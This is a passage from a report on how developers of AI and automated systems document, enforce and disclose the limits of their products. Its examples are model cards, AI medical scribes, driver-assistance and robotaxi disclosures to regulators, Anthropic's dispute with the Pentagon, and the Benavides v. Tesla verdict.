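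Between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes had a failure, depending on how strictly the AI models reviewing them judged each possible error. A vendor that reports a 10% error rate may therefore have a worse product than one that reports 30%. The researchers also could not get a version number from any of the three products. Without one, a hospital can't tell whether the limits it read about still apply to the software its doctors use now.

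### Who reads model cards

Hugging Face's *User Studies*, published in 2022, reports how eight respondents, including two machine-learning engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant, use model cards. On average, they ranked the section on bias, risks and limitations second among the parts they would look at first. They also found it among the hardest sections to write.

This evidence is encouraging but weak, because respondents tended to rank the sections in roughly the order the survey listed them. When asked more openly what they needed to know about a model, more respondents named its task, its training data or how to run it than its limitations. Hugging Face's *Appendix* adds that users care a lot about licences, particularly whether they can legally use a model for a given task. Respondents complained that cards were too technical, too long, too short or empty.

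Interviews have the same weakness. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 30 people as they worked through cards for language models. Some were experts and others were analysts without formal training in machine learning. The researchers concluded that standard cards suit experts better than analysts, who need more guidance. But the researchers gave participants the cards, whereas an analyst at work might copy code from the top of the page and never scroll down to the limitations.

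None of these studies measured whether anyone gave up a use because a card advised against it. The closest evidence is the experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote fuller cards and downloads rose moderately. This shows that cards can affect which model people choose, but someone can download a model because its card looks professional and still use it for a purpose the card excludes.

A better study would record what people do. For example, researchers could ask 200 developers to choose a speech recognition model for a hospital. One model's card would warn against high-risk uses, at the top for half of the developers and at the bottom for the rest. The researchers could then count how many in each group chose that model anyway, and how many planned extra tests.

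### Drivers

Drivers are easier to study than software developers because there are so many of them and cars can record what they do. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, published a survey of about 600 regular users of three driver-assistance systems, all of which require the driver to watch the road. Many users still said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

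| System | Users comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|
| General Motors' Super Cruise | 53% |
| Tesla's Autopilot | 42% |
| Nissan's ProPILOT Assist | 12% |

Unlike Autopilot, Super Cruise works only on mapped highways, yet its users were the most likely to be overconfident. A car that enforces limits on where it can drive itself prevents misuse on other roads, even if the driver doesn't know the limits, but drivers may then trust it too much on the roads where it does work. Super Cruise also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which probably makes them feel less responsible for driving.

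The survey measured attitudes, which may not match how drivers behave. Drivers who feel comfortable treating a car as self-driving may still watch the road, and knowing the manual well may not keep a driver from looking at a phone.

### A customer that rejected the limits

The US Department of Defense knew about two of Anthropic's limits on its model, Claude, and refused to accept them, so clearer documentation would not have helped. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not agree to any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

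Anthropic's two limits rest on different arguments. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be important for national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. The limit on these weapons is a deliberate exclusion, because Anthropic might lift it if the technology improved.

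The Pentagon could answer the reliability argument with evidence, for example by testing a system that intercepts incoming missiles over open sea and showing that it makes fewer mistakes than a human crew. It could also point out that the armed forces have more experience testing weapons than Anthropic does. But Anthropic knows more about how its model fails, and civilians who might be harmed by a mistaken attack have no say in whether the customer accepts the risk.

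Amodei objected to mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. A more accurate model would strengthen that objection by making surveillance more effective. This limit is therefore a policy refusal, and no test result could settle the disagreement. The government can argue that elected officials and courts, not a private company, should decide which surveillance is lawful. Anthropic can reply that the law may not have caught up with what AI makes possible, and that a company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers wrong.

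The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in September 2026 and upheld the designation by two votes to one, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). The argument affects other exclusions too, because a developer can enforce a limit most reliably if it keeps some control over the product, and that control may make a military customer unwilling to buy the product.

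### Warnings at the moment of use

A warning that appears just before a mistake should work better than one in a document read months earlier. A 2024 IIHS study followed 14 people who each drove a Tesla for about a month, covering more than 12,000 miles in total with Autopilot on. The car reminded them to pay attention 3,858 times. Over time they responded faster and fewer reminders escalated to stronger alerts, but they also learned how long they could look away before the next reminder. The warnings changed what the drivers did without necessarily making them more attentive. With only 14 drivers, the results may not apply to everyone.

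AI scribes could give more specific warnings than they do now. A product could highlight any sentence that its speech recognition produced while a separate voice detector detected no voice, and save those highlights even if it deleted the recording. It would have to compare each sentence with the sound at that moment, because the total amount of silence in a recording is a poor predictor of invented text. In Koenecke's study, the recordings that led to invented text were 29% non-vocal on average, compared with 26% for the rest.

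Ontario didn't require scribe users to confirm that they had checked each note. CP24 (2026) reports that the auditor recommended that the software require this confirmation. The confirmation would record that the doctor had accepted responsibility, but a tired doctor can tick a box without reading the note. None of the scribe studies described here measured how many invented sentences doctors catch before they sign, so it isn't known how much protection their review provides.

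### Training

Training can improve understanding. In an IIHS experiment published in 2019, 80 people watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes-Benz with driver assistance. Half first received a short explanation of the dashboard symbols. This group was better at recognising when the car had stopped steering itself, but often still could not explain why. Because the participants only watched videos, the experiment could not show whether training would make them take the wheel sooner.

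Training also can't help people who don't take it. By August 2025, only 3% of the Ontario government's 55,000 staff had completed its optional course on responsible use of AI. That course was general training for civil servants rather than training for doctors on AI scribes, but the low completion rate suggests that an optional course will miss most of the people who need it. A hospital could require doctors to complete a ten-minute session, with real examples of invented text, before they can use a scribe.

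### Limits that software can check

A developer or deployer can express limits in a form that software enforces, in case people overlook written ones. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a structured file that accompanies an AI agent, a system that can take actions by itself. Each rule specifies an actor, an action and the conditions, and whether to allow the action, deny it or refer it to a person. The paper includes such rules for a system that helps decide how urgently patients need care.

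| The system wants to | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest how urgent a case is | Vital signs recorded, risk score below 0.6, confidence of at least 0.8 and no danger signs | Allow |
| Suggest how urgent a case is | Any danger sign, confidence below 0.8, missing vital signs, or chest pain in a patient aged 65 or over | Refer to a person |
| Diagnose or prescribe | Always | Deny |

A separate program can check each action against the rules before it happens and record the result. Enforcing an exclusion then takes several fewer steps, since a doctor using the system doesn't need to have read that it must not prescribe.

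The rules are only as reliable as the information they use. A patient's age is easy to check if the record is correct, but the confidence score is harder to trust, especially in situations the developer excluded. It is also easy to leave gaps in the rules. For example, no rule in the table applies to a 40-year-old patient with complete vital signs and no danger signs when the system has a confidence of 0.9 and a risk score of 0.7. The full file may contain a rule for this patient, but the software should still refer unmatched cases to a person by default.

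Mavračić also describes a program that checks the file itself for missing sections, impossible dates and inconsistent entries. The program doesn't compare the rules with the limits in the underlying model's card. If the developer supports only English and the hospital forgets to include a language rule, the file can still pass. To prevent this, developers could publish their exclusions as structured data. Model cards on Hugging Face already begin with a block of structured data, as Chae and colleagues note, so a developer could list supported languages and excluded uses there. A hospital's software could then block the installation of any product that lacked matching rules.

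Software could use a voice detector to enforce a rule against transcribing silence with Whisper. But it could not tell from the sound alone whether a conversation belonged to a "high-risk domain", so someone would have to declare the product's purpose. A vendor that believed OpenAI's advice didn't apply to scribes would declare a different purpose, and a customer that rejected a limit, as the Pentagon did, could delete the rule if it controlled the software.

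The paper gives worked examples for banking, medicine and defence but reports no trial in a real organisation. A hospital group could run one by adding such rules to its scribes at half its clinics, keeping recordings with patients' consent, and counting the invented sentences left in the notes after doctors signed them.

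## What regulators and the public are told, and why developers hold back

The Pentagon could dispute Anthropic's limits because Anthropic had told it what they were. Other overseers also rely on developers for information, because developers hold the test results and the records of what went wrong.

A developer can withhold an exclusion from its overseer, tell the overseer in confidence, or tell both the overseer and the public. If the overseer doesn't know, nobody outside the company can judge whether the exclusion is reasonable. If only the overseer knows, it can order changes, but passengers can't use the information to decide whether to get in the car, and outside researchers can't check the overseer's judgement. Waymo's published statement that it doesn't offer driverless trips on snowy roads is an example of the third option.

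### What overseers don't hear

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, did not mention in a crash report to NHTSA that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver knocked the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit the pedestrian and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a crash, and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and in 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

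A month after the crash, The Intercept (2023) published details of Cruise's internal assessments of the risk to children. Staff had warned that the cars might not take extra care around children, and that the cars had encountered too few children for a good estimate of the risk. In one test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it with a side mirror at 28 mph. Cruise replied that children were its highest safety priority and that its cars had never hit one on the road. It had estimated that a collision with a child might happen once every 300 million miles, and said it had since improved on that rate.

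Cruise meant its cars to handle streets where children walk, so it had not deliberately excluded children. But parents could not weigh the company's risk estimate against its doubts until someone leaked the documents. Cruise's record of hitting no children was also weak evidence of safety. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver, and even if the true risk had been 30 times its estimate, they would have had about a 60% chance of hitting no children over that distance.

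Regulators can also learn of a problem too late. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes within days. In 2025, the agency told Tesla that it had opened an audit because Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Tesla then asked the agency to keep its marked answers about the delays confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025).

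Sometimes the developer doesn't have the information either. In a June 2026 letter about Tesla's published safety figures, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey pointed out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends crash data to the company. Tesla's automated count may therefore miss some of the worst crashes.

### Seven answers to a senator

On 3 February 2026, Markey (2026) asked seven driverless vehicle companies how often their cars called on remote staff, for example per mile or per trip. He also asked in what proportion of these sessions human input changed the car's driving plan. The answers would give a rough idea of how often the cars meet situations they can't handle alone, including any their developers chose not to support.

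None of the companies gave a figure. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) offered a private briefing instead. The table lists each company's answer and reason.

| Company | Answer about frequency | Reason for not giving a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | It "varies" | Operational details are "highly sensitive proprietary commercial information" |
| May Mobility | It changes continually as the technology improves | The figures "aren't comparable and could be misleading", and competitors could use them |
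| Motional | Gave the share of requests that involved one type of obstacle | None |
| Nuro | Its system handles "the vast majority of driving scenarios" alone | Details could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or reveal trade secrets |
| Tesla | Skipped the question | Some answers would reveal "highly sensitive trade secrets" |
| Waymo | Requests per mile have fallen, and the car resolves most of them before anyone answers | The raw number "is not material" to judging the system, and competitors would learn from it |
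| Zoox | Staff help only when the car asks | None |

Motional published a number without answering the question. The share of its remote sessions that concerned unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by 2026. Motional attributes this to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles, which is plausible. But the share would have fallen just as much if sessions about obstacles had stayed at, say, 90 a month while other sessions rose from 10 to 1,410.

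Waymo disclosed more than most, but outsiders still can't tell from its figures how often its cars get help. It had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time and drove more than 4 million miles a week. If each session took 30 seconds, the cars would get help about once every 3 miles if the assistants were always busy, and about once every 280 miles if they were busy 1% of the time.

Waymo, May Mobility and Aurora objected partly to answering in public. Waymo explained in its letter that Senator Markey might publish or share its answers without legal protection for the company's secrets. Several companies later told Markey's staff their communication delays, which are also technical details, but still withheld how often their vehicles got remote help.

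A single senator can't compel an answer. Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, but acknowledged that it is not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced plans for a bill that would require companies to report on remote assistance.

NHTSA may already have one of the figures that Markey couldn't get. Its *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025) asked Tesla for current figures on human interventions in its robotaxis, both by people in the car and by remote staff. If Tesla provided them, it did so in confidence.

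### Tesla's confidential answers

NHTSA sent that request on 8 May 2025, about a month before Tesla planned to launch its robotaxi service in Austin. Many of the questions were about situations the robotaxi would not support. The agency asked for the exact limits of the robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD), which of those limits the car monitored and which were left to staff, and what the car would do when it exceeded one. It also asked how Tesla would keep passengers safe in sun glare, fog, dust, rain or snow, and whether the answer differed if the bad weather began during a ride.

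Tesla claimed that all its answers to NHTSA about its robotaxi deployment were confidential (Reuters, *Tesla wants US to withhold all answers on robotaxi deployment*, 2025). NHTSA responded that federal law restricts its ability to release what companies label as confidential. In August, NHTSA recorded that Tesla had made the same claim for its entire reply to a set of follow-up questions (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025). Those questions included the size of the robotaxi fleet (Bloomberg Law, *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month*, 2025). A year earlier, Tesla had also claimed confidentiality for its whole response to an information request (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla*, 2024).

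The public learned of some exclusions when Reuters reported that Tesla planned to avoid bad weather and difficult intersections, and would not carry anyone under 18. The age limit is clear, but a passenger who sees dark clouds can't tell what Tesla counts as bad weather, or what the car will do if it starts raining during the trip.

In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla argued that releasing the information it had marked about eight crashes would cause substantial competitive harm by revealing what its software can do, what data its cars record and how it investigates incidents. It added that it customarily keeps such information private. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2019, the exemption for business secrets in American freedom-of-information law has depended largely on whether a company customarily and actually keeps the information private, so a company that has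 always done so has a stronger claim to the exemption.

#### Two crashes under remote control

NHTSA publishes the crash reports it receives, but a company can ask it to withhold the description of what happened. Tesla did this until May 2026. According to ArenaEV, two crashes caused by remote operators became public only when Tesla removed the redactions from older reports. In July 2025 an operator in Austin took control of a car, drove it over a kerb at 8 mph and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

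Senator Markey had asked every company about crashes in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla replied on 26 March 2026, after both crashes, and skipped that question too. It said it used remote driving only as a last resort and limited the speed to 10 mph. This was consistent with both crashes, but Tesla did not mention either of them.

Waymo and Zoox told Markey that they don't ask NHTSA to withhold their crash descriptions. If two direct competitors can publish this information, the commercial harm is probably smaller than Tesla feared, though one company's descriptions could reveal more than another's.

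Published information can go unnoticed. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, including four fatal crashes that the public had never connected to those systems. The count doesn't show that the systems caused the crashes. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how far the cars drove with the systems on. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for those distances by month.

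### The radar document

In 2021 Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance system, which had used both radar and cameras, to rely on cameras alone. NHTSA is investigating nine crashes in which Full Self-Driving (Supervised) may have failed to detect that glare, fog or dust had reduced its visibility, or to warn the driver in time. Tesla gave the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" during the investigation.

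On 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for the emails, meeting notes, safety assessments and test records behind Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document. The agency wrote that the document seemed particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a system that relies on cameras. The public learned the document's title from this letter, but not its contents, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

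The title alone proves little, because the document might show that Tesla's engineers expected more crashes without radar, or it might describe a single feature that Tesla later replaced. The answer affects how to classify the problem. If Tesla knew that cameras failed in thick dust and chose not to support driving in it, thick dust was a deliberate exclusion that the car did not enforce. If Tesla believed the cameras would work in thick dust, their failure was at first unknown to the company.

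Answers to other questions in the letter could help resolve this. NHTSA asked which conditions the system can't recognise, how Tesla tells customers about its limits in poor visibility, and how well customers understand them. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The agency then listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Tesla claimed that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". If Tesla's private answers list conditions that the system can't recognise, they will contradict what Tesla and Musk told the public.

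Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and it could be fined up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond. On 6 August the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including the one about the radar document (NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026)). The answer about which conditions the system can't recognise was still due on 12 August. Tesla can ask for confidential treatment of any of its answers.

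### Waymo's permit file

In January 2022, Waymo sued the California DMV to keep parts of its permit application from the public. The DMV had the full application, and someone had requested it under the state's public-records law. The disputed parts covered how the cars handled certain conditions, when they needed remote help and how the company responded to collisions.

Waymo argued that competitors could use the information and that other companies might avoid California if they couldn't protect their secrets there. The DMV took no position, and in February a judge granted a preliminary injunction that kept the disputed parts secret.

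Waymo had given the information to the regulator, which could refuse the permit, so the lawsuit doesn't mean that the company had hidden a danger. But residents who objected to driverless cars on their streets had to argue without some of the evidence the regulator had used. California's current rules require more detailed safety filings, so deciding which parts to publish matters more now than it did in 2022.

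### A school district asks for an exclusion

Overseers sometimes know about a failure before the developer has fixed it, and can ask the developer to stop operating where it occurs. Cameras on school buses in Austin recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. In November 2025 the school district asked Waymo to stop driving during morning and afternoon loading times until it had solved the problem. The district reported that some of the violations had happened after Waymo updated its software.

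Waymo didn't agree to stop driving at school bus loading times. It pointed to its record of injuring far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, and it recalled the software in December. Its cars were still driving at loading time on 12 January 2026, when one of them passed another school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

The district could only ask, because Texas leaves regulating driverless cars to the state. Waymo could easily have met the request by not sending cars out at certain hours. But that would have removed the service from the whole city for much of the day, and some passengers would have driven themselves instead. Waymo could have offered to avoid only the streets on bus routes at those times, if the district shared its timetable. This would have protected most of the children with much less disruption to passengers.

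### Why silence should be bad news

An economic theory predicts much more voluntary disclosure than these cases show. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose five robotaxi companies need remote help 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 times per 10,000 miles, and a city wants to choose the one that needs the least. The city knows the five figures but not which company has which, and it can check any figure a company discloses.

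If all five companies stay silent, the city assumes each needs help 30 times, the average. The two best companies can look better by disclosing. The city then knows the others are worse, so it raises its estimate for them, which gives the next-best company a reason to disclose.

| Companies still silent | City's estimate for each | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 | 30 | 10 and 20 |
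| 30, 40 and 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 40 and 50 | 45 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | Nobody |

Eventually only the worst company stays silent, and others can infer its figure from that. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked in practice, regulators would hardly need to require disclosure.

The outcome of Markey's inquiry doesn't fit this theory well. All seven companies withheld the figure, including the one that needs the least help. That company apparently saw no advantage in disclosing it, or thought the disadvantages were greater.

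#### Disclosure has costs

Suppose a company gains $1 million for each point by which the city lowers its estimate, but disclosing its figure costs $12 million because competitors learn from it. The company that needs help 10 times still discloses, because lowering the city's estimate from 30 to 10 is worth $20 million. The city's estimate for the rest rises to 35, so the company that needs help 20 times gains $15 million by disclosing and does so too. The estimate then rises to 40. The company that needs help 30 times would gain only $10 million, so it stays silent, as do the two that need help more often.

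If disclosure costs $25 million, even the best of the five companies stays silent. A city would then be wrong to treat them all as bad, because it couldn't tell from their silence which were better.

#### The developer may not have tested

In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed that unravelling can also stop when outsiders don't know whether a company has the information. A developer that withholds bad results can then look the same as one that never ran the test.

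Suppose 100 developers sell medical chatbots, and 50 of them have tested theirs in Quechua. Ten of those 50 found dangerous advice in 10% of answers, another ten in 20%, and so on up to 50%. The untested chatbots give dangerous advice in 30% of answers on average. Developers that found rates of 30% or less disclose them, while those that found 40% or 50% stay silent. A clinic should then expect a rate of about 34% from a silent developer's chatbot, because most silent developers haven't tested, so the chatbots with rates of 40% and 50% look safer than they are.

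A regulator could make poor results harder to hide by requiring every developer to state whether it has tested a language, even if it doesn't publish the results. A clinic would then have good reason to suspect a developer that had tested Quechua but wouldn't disclose the result. The rule would need a penalty for lying, and it shouldn't make untested products look safer than tested ones, or developers would have a reason to stop testing.

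#### People trust silence too much

Unravelling also requires people to treat silence with suspicion. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, while the first player earned more for a higher one.

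In theory, a silent player should have a 1, because anyone with a higher number gains by revealing it. In the experiment, players tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones, including some above 1. Guessers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high on average. The silent players largely expected this and benefited from it. Guessers did better when they learned the true number after each round.

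Robotaxi passengers rarely get such feedback. Someone who rides safely through light rain never finds out how close the car was to its limit or how often remote staff helped it. A laboratory game with small stakes can't show exactly how passengers or regulators behave, but regulators should do better than passengers because they can ask again and demand records.

Like the players, the companies chose what to disclose. Waymo told Markey that its cars had been in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, but withheld how often the cars needed help. The withheld figure isn't necessarily bad, since Waymo may have withheld it because disclosure itself had drawbacks.

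### Are the companies' reasons good?

The argument about trade secrets is strongest for technical details. A competitor could save years of work by knowing exactly how Tesla detects fog and at what confidence it alerts the driver, but would learn very little from a statement that the car doesn't support dense fog. The case for keeping the frequency of remote help secret falls between these two. Waymo is probably right that competitors could use it to estimate its costs and rate of progress. But Waymo told Markey that its ratio of remote staff to vehicles was confidential, and in the same letter disclosed that it had about 70 assistants on duty and more than 3,000 vehicles, which works out to roughly one assistant for every 43 vehicles.

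How serious Nuro's security concern is depends on whether an attacker could create the unsupported situation. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, so people do exploit weaknesses they discover. But nobody can create a snowstorm, so disclosing that a company's cars avoid snow gives an attacker almost no help. The concern is more serious for language models. If a developer announced that its safety filter missed most dangerous requests in Quechua, someone seeking instructions for a poison would know which language to use. The developer could tell clinics that it doesn't support Quechua and give the filter's results only to regulators.

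May Mobility's worry about misleading comparisons is also reasonable. Suppose one company's cars request help 100 times per 10,000 miles but resolve 95 of those requests themselves before anyone answers. Another company's cars request help only 20 times over the same distance but need an answer every time. The first company looks five times worse, although its cars need an answer only a quarter as often. Waymo's cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed alone, and a company that expected bad headlines might remove such precautions.

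Companies could avoid this problem by counting only the sessions in which a person's input changed what the car did. Markey had asked for that proportion, and none of the companies provided it. They would also need a common definition, because one company might count a request to confirm a dead traffic light and another might not. In an example from Markey's letter, a former Waymo operator reportedly said in 2021 that they intervened about 30 times a day, while Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles the year before. The two figures may have measured different things, but outsiders can't tell without shared definitions.

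A company that discloses when its competitors don't also gets all the bad publicity. If only Waymo published how often its cars need human help, reporters would write about Waymo, and its competitors could avoid the coverage. A rule that applied to all seven companies would remove this disadvantage, so a company might reasonably refuse to volunteer its figure and still support a law requiring everyone to publish theirs.

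The public most needs information when people can act on it or have no choice about the risk. A passenger who knows that a robotaxi might stop halfway on a foggy night can take a taxi with a human driver instead. A pedestrian never agreed to share the road with the robotaxi, and can influence the risk only by supporting or opposing the rules that govern it. Both need to know which conditions the company excludes and how often its cars encounter them anyway, though they don't need the software's source code.

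### Confidential filing with a public summary

A regulator can meet much of this need by requiring a full confidential filing and a public summary. NHTSA already requires a company that wants to keep part of a response secret to submit one complete copy and one public copy with the secret parts removed. But a company can claim that its whole response is confidential, as Tesla did, and the public then sees none of it while that claim stands.

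To prevent this, a regulator could decide in advance which facts a company may not withhold. For a robotaxi service, it could divide the information like this.

| Subject | Public summary | Confidential filing |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | The visibility at which service stops | How the sensors measure visibility |
| Leaving the supported conditions | Whether the car stops, asks for help or continues | The software that makes the decision |
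| Remote help | Sessions per 10,000 miles that changed the car's plan | Recordings and staffing plans |
| Testing | Which conditions the company tested, and how many times | The full test results |
| Crashes | What happened and which conditions were present | Raw sensor data and personal details |

The FDA already publishes summaries of medical devices. Waymo and Zoox leave their crash descriptions unredacted, which suggests that companies can publish useful safety information and stay in business.

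This arrangement still depends on the regulator reading the confidential filing. A company could write a reassuring summary of a worrying test, and only someone with access to the filing would notice. The regulator therefore needs enough engineers to compare the two, and the power to correct a summary or reject an excessive claim of secrecy. It could also let independent researchers examine some of the files under a confidentiality agreement.

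The summary should come out before the service starts, with changes published as they happen. NHTSA doesn't approve driverless systems in advance, so it often asks its detailed questions after a crash. By the time the agency asked about "Radar Saves Us", Tesla had been moving its cars away from radar for about five years.

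## What a written exclusion changes in law

Publishing an exclusion doesn't automatically make a developer less responsible for what happens when someone ignores it. Under American and European product liability law, a stated limit counts in the developer's favour but may not excuse a product the developer could have made safer. The EU's AI Act requires deployers to respect stated limits and, in some cases, to take over the developer's duties. A contract can also shift responsibility, but only between the parties who agreed to it.

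### Defects and warnings in American law

Product liability law lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer. The rules vary by state, but two kinds of claim matter most for exclusions. In a design defect claim, the injured person argues that the whole product line was unreasonably dangerous. In a failure-to-warn claim, they argue that the manufacturer didn't adequately explain a danger.

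Florida courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without that design. Both tests cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a manufacturer can be liable for an accident during a use its manual forbids. But the manufacturer doesn't have to make a product that nobody can misuse, or warn of dangers that are obvious or that the user already knows.

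The American Law Institute publishes summaries of the law that courts often follow. Its 1965 summary lets a seller assume that people will read and obey a warning, and doesn't treat a product as defective if it is safe for those who do. Its 1998 summary instead requires a reasonable safer design if a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place.

Suppose drivers are likely to use a steering feature on roads it can't handle, causing 20 injuries that cost $1 million each. A warning in the manual would prevent two of them. Blocking the feature on those roads would prevent 16 and cost $2 million. The total cost would be $18 million with only the warning and $6 million with only the block. A court following the 1965 approach could clear the manufacturer because drivers should have obeyed the manual, whereas a court following the 1998 approach would ask why the manufacturer didn't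 build the block.

A warning shifts more responsibility away from the maker when the person who receives it is a professional. American courts generally hold that the maker of a prescription device can meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor. A doctor who knowingly uses the device off-label therefore has weaker grounds for blaming the maker than a driver who never read the car's manual has for blaming the carmaker.

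### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, reached down for it and drove through a T-junction at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

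Card Sound Road is a rural, undivided two-lane road with little lighting, and pedestrians often use it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) says Tesla's manual limited Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". The manual also told drivers not to use Autosteer where pedestrians or cyclists might be present. Tesla didn't enforce these limits, so the driver, McGee, could still turn on Autosteer on Card Sound Road.

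Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. The two sides disagreed about four main questions.

| Question | Tesla's argument | The plaintiffs' argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides where to use Autopilot? | The driver, according to industry guidance in 2019 | Tesla could have blocked it on unsuitable roads, as General Motors did with Super Cruise |
| Who caused the crash? | McGee alone | McGee and a design that made drivers complacent |
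| Should the car have reacted? | Its emergency braking was not designed for the side of a parked vehicle | It detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but didn't brake or sound an alert |
| Were the warnings adequate? | The danger of not watching the road is obvious, and the manual had pages of warnings | The manual was hard to reach on the touchscreen, and Tesla's publicity exaggerated what Autopilot could do |

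#### What the judge left to the jury

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a jury could hear the claims about design and warnings. Her order described what a reasonable jury could conclude from the evidence but did not decide who was right.

Autopilot's cruise control already limited the speed to 45 mph away from highways, which undermines any suggestion that Tesla had no practical way to restrict Autosteer by road type. McGee had exceeded that limit by pressing the accelerator. Tesla also had records of his misuse. In the three months he owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention, and he often got around the lockouts by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again.

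Tesla's best argument was about causation. The plaintiffs' experts admitted that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. The judge replied that the plaintiffs only had to show that a defect was probably a substantial factor in the crash, not the only cause. A driver who knows the car isn't steering itself will plausibly look away for less time, though nobody could prove what McGee would have done.

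The judge considered the on-screen warnings separately from those in the manual. The screen displayed messages to keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but none mentioned that drivers could otherwise be hurt or killed. She therefore treated these messages as instructions, which don't satisfy the duty to warn.

The manual did mention injury and death, and its wording appeared accurate and clear, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, not reading a warning usually defeats a claim that it was poor, because better wording would have made no difference. That rule doesn't apply if the manufacturer is to blame for the user not reading the warning, and a jury could decide whether the touchscreen manual was too hard to reach.

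McGee knew he was responsible for the car, but thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. The judge therefore didn't accept that the danger was obvious to him. She distinguished between knowing that it is dangerous to drive without looking and knowing that Autopilot won't help a driver who does this.

Earlier Autopilot trials had concerned people inside the Teslas, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to Tesla's limits and had no reason to read them. Florida lets bystanders sue over a warning that the manufacturer should have given someone else. However, the judge dismissed the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented Autopilot, because neither Benavides nor Angulo had relied on anything Tesla told them.

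#### The verdict

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla (Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025)). It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. That share consisted of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

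The award doesn't show how much the missing road restriction mattered to the jurors, because the plaintiffs also criticised the driver monitoring, braking and warnings.

Tesla's written limits may even have hurt it on punitive damages, because a manual that lists unsuitable roads helps to show that the manufacturer knew about the danger. The judge ruled that a jury could find that Tesla showed reckless disregard for human life by refusing to restrict Autopilot as the NTSB had recommended in 2017, even though it could have done so.

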